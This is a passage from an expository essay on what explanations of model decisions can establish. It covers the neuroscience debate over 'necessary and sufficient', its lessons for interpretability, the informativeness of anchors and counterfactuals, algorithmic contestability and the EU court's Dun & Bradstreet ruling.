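Neuroscientists had a similar argument about real neurons. They often inhibit a group of neurons to see whether a behaviour stops, and activate the same group to see whether the behaviour starts. They can do this with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. If both experiments succeed, researchers may call the neurons "necessary and sufficient" for the behaviour.

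Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argued that calling a neuron "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour misapplies a term from logic. In logic, a necessary and sufficient condition is equivalent to the thing it is a condition for. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is equivalent to being a square. Triggering a behaviour in an experiment doesn't establish an equivalence like this. Neurocritic (2018), in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, quotes their point that activating one neuron may be enough to trigger an effect but not to carry out the whole process.

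A 2018 editorial in Nature, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience*, gave the example of *eyeless*, a gene that fruit flies need to develop a retina. Biologists often call the gene necessary and sufficient, although retinal development also requires other genes. The editorial also reported the Yoshiharas' concern that the phrase can be too strict. Researchers define a "command neuron" as one that is necessary and sufficient to initiate a behaviour, which excludes the Mauthner cell, the neuron responsible for a fast escape reflex in fish. The Yoshiharas proposed "indispensable and inducing" instead, but they mainly recommended stating the limits of each experiment in full.

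Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use "necessity and sufficiency" as shorthand for the results of two experiments. A gene is necessary if disabling it prevents a process, and sufficient if increasing its activity causes the process to occur in excess, or at an unusual time or place. Geneticists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that it would work by itself. A redundant gene can be sufficient without being necessary, which is not a contradiction because the two words describe separate results.

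They accepted that the phrase is more ambiguous for groups of neurons, since one subset might trigger the behaviour while another is needed for it. They suggested saying that the neurons are "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". They also distinguished between a component being necessary and playing a direct role. A car needs petrol, but adding more to the tank doesn't make it go faster, while pressing the accelerator does.

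The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay later questioned whether the terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" suit complex systems. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, she argues that a behaviour depends on many conditions that are sufficient only together, and that neuroscientists almost never know all of them. Chemical signals can change how a brain circuit works, so activating the same neurons can have different effects in slightly different experiments. She recommends building models of the whole process and testing them with such experiments.

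Lindsay's point about background conditions applies to artificial networks too. Patching a head's activity restores an answer only because the rest of the network is in a suitable state, and another prompt may change that state. But researchers can record every activation in an artificial network and repeat a run exactly, so they can investigate those conditions in far more detail than in a brain.

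Compensation also occurs in both brains and neural networks. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses the argument that brain damage can't prove a region necessary, because it also changes how distant regions work. The paper accepts this when the effects of damage vary with time or context, or when other regions can do the same job, but allows claims of necessity in more stable cases. Anderson and Sternberg add that switching neurons off briefly can reveal effects that permanent damage hides, because the brain has less time to adapt. GPT-2's backup heads respond within the same run, so speed doesn't help there, but researchers can prevent the compensation by holding those heads at their normal activity.

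When experiments show that a whole layer is both necessary and sufficient for an answer, the heads that restore the answer may not be the ones whose removal destroys it. An early layer may also be more like petrol than the accelerator, in that removing it ruins the model's answer about Mary and John along with everything else the model can do. Barez and colleagues therefore also measure specificity, which is an intervention's effect on the behaviour in question divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of others.

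Anderson and Sternberg's defence of the shorthand is harder to apply to mechanistic interpretability. The defence works if readers know which experiment each word refers to, and geneticists have used the words this way for about 70 years. In mechanistic interpretability, "sufficient" can mean that patching a component restores the behaviour, as in *reward-lens*, or that the behaviour remains when everything else is replaced, as in Barez and colleagues' definition. In the OR network, P alone passes the first test but fails the second, because the second also switches off the output unit. Researchers who call a component sufficient should therefore say which experiment they ran and what they did with the rest of the network.

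## What the recipient of an explanation can conclude

Suppose the bank has properly tested its explanation and correctly tells applicant B that high debt and the lack of a guarantor were enough for the rejection, and that low debt would have led to approval. B usually needs to know more than this to work out how the model treats other applicants or to argue that the bank made a mistake.

### What B learns about the model

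An explanation helps B predict the model's behaviour only if it rules out some of the ways in which the model might behave. Say B knows that the model gives each of the eight kinds of applicant a yes or a no, and nothing else about it. There are 2⁸ = 256 such models, and 128 of them reject B. Further information reduces the number:

| What B learns besides the rejection | Models still possible |
|---|---|
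| Nothing | 128 |
| High debt and no guarantor are sufficient for rejection | 64 |
| With low debt, B would have got the loan | 64 |
| Both of these statements | 32 |
| The model rejects exactly half of the four kinds of applicant with high debt | 48 |

The last row amounts to an anchor, "if high debt, then reject", with a precision of 50% when all eight kinds are equally common.

Günther and colleagues define an "informative" explanation along these lines. Let F be the set of functions that the recipient considers possible. F_predict contains the functions in F that give the explained input x₀ its actual output, and F_explain contains those for which the explanation is also true. The explanation is "non-trivial" if it excludes at least one function. It is informative if

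Pr(F_explain|_S ⊊ F_predict|_S) > 0,

where S is a random sample of n inputs and F|_S is the set of output patterns that functions in F can produce on S. In words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation excludes a pattern of outputs that was possible before.

"The model rejected you because it rejected you" is completely faithful but trivial, since B already knew it. An explanation can also be non-trivial without being informative. A decision tree's output changes only at its splits, so its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is zero almost everywhere. If B learns that the gradient at their file is zero, they can exclude trees that split exactly at their debt or income. But one can shift such a split slightly without changing any decision in a sample, so B still can't exclude any pattern of decisions.

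Every statement in the table is informative, because a random sample may include the kinds of applicant that it concerns. The theorems of Günther and colleagues cover a different situation, in which features are continuous amounts and a random applicant almost never has exactly the same income and debt as a given person. The results below then hold for decision trees:

| Explanation | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
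|---|---|---|
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with precision 1 | informative | informative |
| Some input with a different decision | uninformative | informative |
| Closest input with a different decision | informative | informative |

### Rules with exceptions

Suppose the bank's model is a decision tree that uses exact amounts, and B receives the rule "if debt is over $20,000, then reject", with a precision of 95%. The rule excludes no pattern of decisions on a random sample of a thousand applicants, because for any pattern, some tree gives exactly those decisions and still makes the rule 95% precise. This tree has a tiny box around each sampled applicant and gives everyone in the box the decision chosen for that applicant. The boxes are so small that the ones marked for approval contain less than 5% of the cases the rule covers. The tree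 then approves just enough other cases to bring the share up to 5%, and rejects everyone else, including B.

This construction may need a tree with thousands of leaves, the endpoints that each give one decision. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a tree of depth 3 has at most eight. Some patterns require all eight leaves and result in a tree that approves more than half of the cases the rule covers. The rule can't be 95% precise for such a tree, so B can exclude those patterns. If the precision is 100%, B doesn't need to know the depth, because the model rejects practically everyone the rule covers.

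A rule with 95% precision is still useful. In the proof, Günther and colleagues choose the tree after seeing the sample, but a bank trains its model before new applicants arrive. If ten random applicants with debts over $20,000 apply, the chance that the model approves all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. So B can be nearly certain that the model will reject at least one of them, and should expect it to reject most. But B can't be certain about any particular applicant, and the exceptions could include everyone who closely resembles B. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future research.

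Collecting more anchors can help if they overlap, because two imperfect rules sometimes combine into a perfect one, but it doesn't help if they cover separate groups. Suppose "debt over $25,000" has a precision of 90% for rejection, and "debt over $20,000" covers twice as many applicants with a precision of 95%. Both groups then contain the same number of approvals. All the approvals must therefore be among people who owe more than $25,000, so the model rejects everyone who owes between $20,000 and $25,000.

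### What a counterfactual adds

Decision trees with no depth limit can fit any finite set of points, and so can continuous and differentiable functions. If B learns only that some other input would have received a different decision, that input is one more point to fit, and every pattern of decisions on a random sample remains possible.

The closest counterfactual is informative because the model gives every nearer input the original decision. If B owes $30,000 and the closest approved file has a debt of just under $20,000, B learns that no smaller change would have led to approval, including a smaller combined change to income and debt. A verifier gives the same kind of guarantee when it proves that a decision stays the same within a small radius. The word "closest" therefore adds a claim of sufficiency to the counterfactual, and B learns about other applicants from that claim.

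Few practical methods are guaranteed to find the closest input. Finding the smallest change to any single feature isn't enough either, because the resulting guarantee covers only people who match B exactly on every other feature, and a random applicant almost never does.

A limit on how quickly the model's score can change also makes ordinary counterfactuals informative, if the bank reports the counterfactual's score. Suppose a model uses only debt, gives scores from −1 to 1, and approves applicants who score above zero. B knows that a $1,000 change in debt moves the score by at most 0.1. If the counterfactual has a score of 0.2, the model must also approve everyone whose debt differs from the counterfactual's by less than $2,000.

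Shapley values are no better than imperfect anchors in this respect. The usual version depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. A random applicant almost never shares B's exact income or debt, so a deep enough tree can have the right Shapley values and still make any decisions on the sample. This holds even for models that add up one tree per feature, where Shapley values correctly describe each feature's contribution.

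### Acting on an explanation

The definition measures what B learns about random applicants, but B may care about only one other file. If the bank says that B would get the loan with a debt of $10,000, B can repay $20,000 and apply again. The counterfactual is uninformative by this definition, but it guarantees that B will get the loan as long as the bank keeps the same model and nothing else in the file changes.

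That condition is hard to meet. B's income might rise by $50 in the meantime, and an arbitrarily complex model could then reject the new file. Günther and colleagues point out that people who act on counterfactuals assume such small differences won't matter. They also expect people to read a gradient as a guide to moderate changes, and a doctor to use Shapley values to predict what would happen if a patient's condition changed.

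A bank can justify B's assumption by adding either a fact about the model, such as the depth of the tree, or a range around the counterfactual within which the decision stays the same. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, since their definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals or whether anyone could extract that information. They think uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data and debugging code, where a wrong guess does little harm.

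The theorems assume that the explanation is exact and honest and that the data are tabular. The results also depend on what the recipient already knows. A recipient who knows that a function is linear learns everything about it from a gradient, but one who already knows the slope learns nothing.

### Whether the decision was right

B can accept the rejection and try to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse, or B can contest the decision as wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that explanations are much less useful for contestation than researchers have assumed. They start by separating three decisions:

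- The **normatively correct** decision is to approve the people who would in fact repay.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is to approve someone with features x if p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true probability that a person with those features repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.
- The **actual** decision uses the model's estimate of that probability and the features in the bank's records, and either may be wrong.

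A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the one the decision-maker would want if it knew the true outcome, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the one its own standard gives for the person's known features. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and rejects an applicant whose features imply a 70% chance, but who would have repaid. The decision is normatively contestable because the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it is not epistemically contestable because the bank applied its standard correctly. "Normative" refers only to the bank's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside the objection that those aims, or a model's use of race, are unjust.

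A much weaker claim is that a decision is "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision for some input within a small distance of the person's. Most models make such errors, so this claim alone gives the bank little reason to change its decision.

Counterfactuals can support the weaker claim when combined with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If B and a nearly identical applicant deserve the same decision but get different ones, the model is wrong about at least one of them, though not necessarily about B.

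In a version of the counterexample by Freiesleben and colleagues, each loan applicant has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their probability of repaying. The bank should approve applicants at 0.5 or above, but its model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. It rejects someone at 0.2 and approves someone at 0.26, although the two are very similar. The model should have rejected both, so the person at 0.2 has found a real error but has no claim to a loan.

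Such conflicts also occur with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on the German credit data and found a rejected applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The tree would have accepted the same person for 1,382. This conflicts with the intuition that similar applicants should get similar decisions and with the expectation that asking for more money shouldn't help. The tree classified only 68% of the test cases correctly, slightly below the 70% it would have reached by rating everyone a good risk.

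LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If LIME shows that a feature lowers the score when the feature should raise it, and LIME approximates the model well enough, then the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near the input being explained. In the same example, the score wrongly falls as x rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the model still correctly approves everyone in that range.

Anchors can conflict with a person's beliefs about what counts as a good enough reason. Suppose an anchor for B's rejection has a precision of 95%, and large savings are sufficient to deserve a loan. If more than 5% of similar applicants meet the anchor's conditions and also have large savings, the exceptions to the anchor can't include them all, so the model must reject some people who deserve a loan. This follows whenever the overlap between the two rules has a probability greater than 1 minus the anchor's precision.

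This doesn't show that the model is wrong about B, who may not have large savings. In the counterexample for anchors, the person is at 0.55, where approval is correct, while the intuition is about people below 0.5, whom the bank should reject. If B does have large savings, the rejection was wrong. But B could have worked that out from the rejection and the rule about savings, so the anchor adds nothing to the argument.

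### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- other equally good models disagree about the person
- the bank's record contains an error, and correcting it changes the decision
- facts that the model didn't consider would change the decision

Disagreement arises because a bank could usually have trained many models that fit its data about equally well. Some differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed. Suppose 70 of 100 such models reject B and 30 approve. Then 70 are wrong about B if B deserves a loan, and 30 are wrong otherwise. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about B, provided B's record is accurate.

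This 30% describes the choice of a model, not the rejection B received. If B doesn't deserve a loan, all 70 models that reject B are right. The models' disagreement shows how much the decision depended on arbitrary choices in training. B can fairly complain about that, but the disagreement doesn't show that the rejection was wrong.

An error in the record is more decisive. If the file lists a debt that B has already repaid, and the model approves the corrected file, the rejection was epistemically incorrect, assuming the model itself is right. A bank that relies on the model can hardly reject that assumption. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend showing people the data the bank holds about them and letting them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

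New facts can change a decision that was correct given the features the model used. If software flags a student for cheating, the student can produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence by proving that, if two models each use their features optimally, the one with more features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions than the other.

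Their proof works for a threshold of one half but not for every threshold. Suppose every applicant appears to have a 90% chance of repaying and the bank requires 85%. The bank approves them all and is wrong about 10%. New evidence then shows that half of them are certain to repay and the other half have an 80% chance. The bank now rejects the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 40% of all applicants. It may still be better off, because such a high threshold makes sense only if a default costs much more than turning away a good customer. There is still a case for considering new facts if we weight errors by their cost.

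### Enough evidence for a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence sufficient to overturn a decision from evidence sufficient to trigger a review, and require only the second. Evidence meets their standard if it shows a serious possibility of error.

The theorems about contestation are compatible with this standard. When a counterfactual conflicts with a sound intuition about similar cases, the proof shows that the model is wrong on one of two inputs, B's own or the counterfactual. That is stronger evidence than the general fact that models make mistakes. It seems a reasonable basis for asking someone to review B's file, but it doesn't determine what the reviewer should decide.

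Counterfactuals are most useful when they change a feature that the decision-maker shouldn't have used. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough for a complaint by itself. Other cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests. Showing that he would have got an interview with a better test result helps his case, but he also has to show that his illness caused the low score and had little or no bearing on how well he could do the job.

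A complaint about discrimination can rest on a counterfactual that isn't the closest one. Suppose Kenji, a job applicant, would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. An employer that reports only the smallest change might mention just the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too. Otherwise, an employer could choose the explanations that suit it, a practice known as "explanation hacking".

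The counterfactuals that help people contest a decision also tend to differ from those that help with recourse. A counterfactual that changes someone's race or age may help them contest a decision, but they can't easily change either. Recourse requires changes they can make, such as gaining experience or repaying a debt.

Checking the forbidden features one at a time can miss discrimination. A non-white woman might get an interview if she were a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex were different. Similarly, B would need both lower debt and a guarantor to get the premium loan. With ten forbidden yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

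Counterfactuals can also suggest which new facts to present. In another example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but it would not predict this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense in general because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which assumption to challenge, if he knows enough about nutrition and his illness to see the connection.

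Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the record. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its file overstates her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that a lower ratio would have led to approval, she could calculate that hers is already low enough and discover the error. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual. Showing her the record would be simpler and more reliable.

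Huang and Grote accept that counterfactuals are easy to understand as sentences, and cite psychological research finding that children learn to reason about past alternatives between the ages of five and twelve. Recognizing that a counterfactual is evidence of a mistake is harder, and can take legal, statistical or medical knowledge. They compare this to seeing a doctor about a headache, where patients know their own habits but often don't know which ones matter.

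They propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves and ask the model several questions. Case workers who know the system would help them decide what to ask. The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access. The two papers disagree about how much evidence contesting a decision requires, but both conclude that a single explanation chosen by the decision-maker is usually not enough.

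### What EU law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a company fully automates. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed what companies must provide.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. She asked how the company had reached this result. It gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". This claim concerns neither necessity nor sufficiency, and CK couldn't tell from it what had counted against her or what would have changed the result. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company hadn't explained enough,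 but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the decision.

A second Austrian court then appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify the information. With all this, CK could have recalculated her score with different data and tested almost any claim about what was necessary or sufficient for the result. But the list raised questions about trade secrets and other people's data, and the Austrian court referred the case to the EU court.

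On 27 February 2025, the EU court ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach a result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarizes the ruling as requiring the company to explain the procedure and principles, not disclose the algorithm. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that wants to protect a trade secret has to raise this with a court or authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

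This is more demanding than the U.S. rules on credit denials, which require lenders to give the principal reasons but not to explain how they counted against the applicant. It should help people find errors in their records, since they can learn which of their data the company used. But a description of procedure and principles may not be precise enough for someone to calculate what the result would have been with a different income or address. They might still have to rely on the company's own counterfactuals for that.

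According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence they recommend. In many cases, it guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. They read the right to express a point of view as a right to submit new facts, and the right to an explanation as broad enough to include running the model on other inputs. Under one of the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, companies should also correct inaccurate data and minimize the risk of errors.

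Their argument is weakest for disagreement between models, because it would require a company to train and check many models that it doesn't intend to use. They acknowledge this burden and the risk that access to a model could expose business secrets. They reply that if a company can't give people the means to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether the company should automate those decisions.
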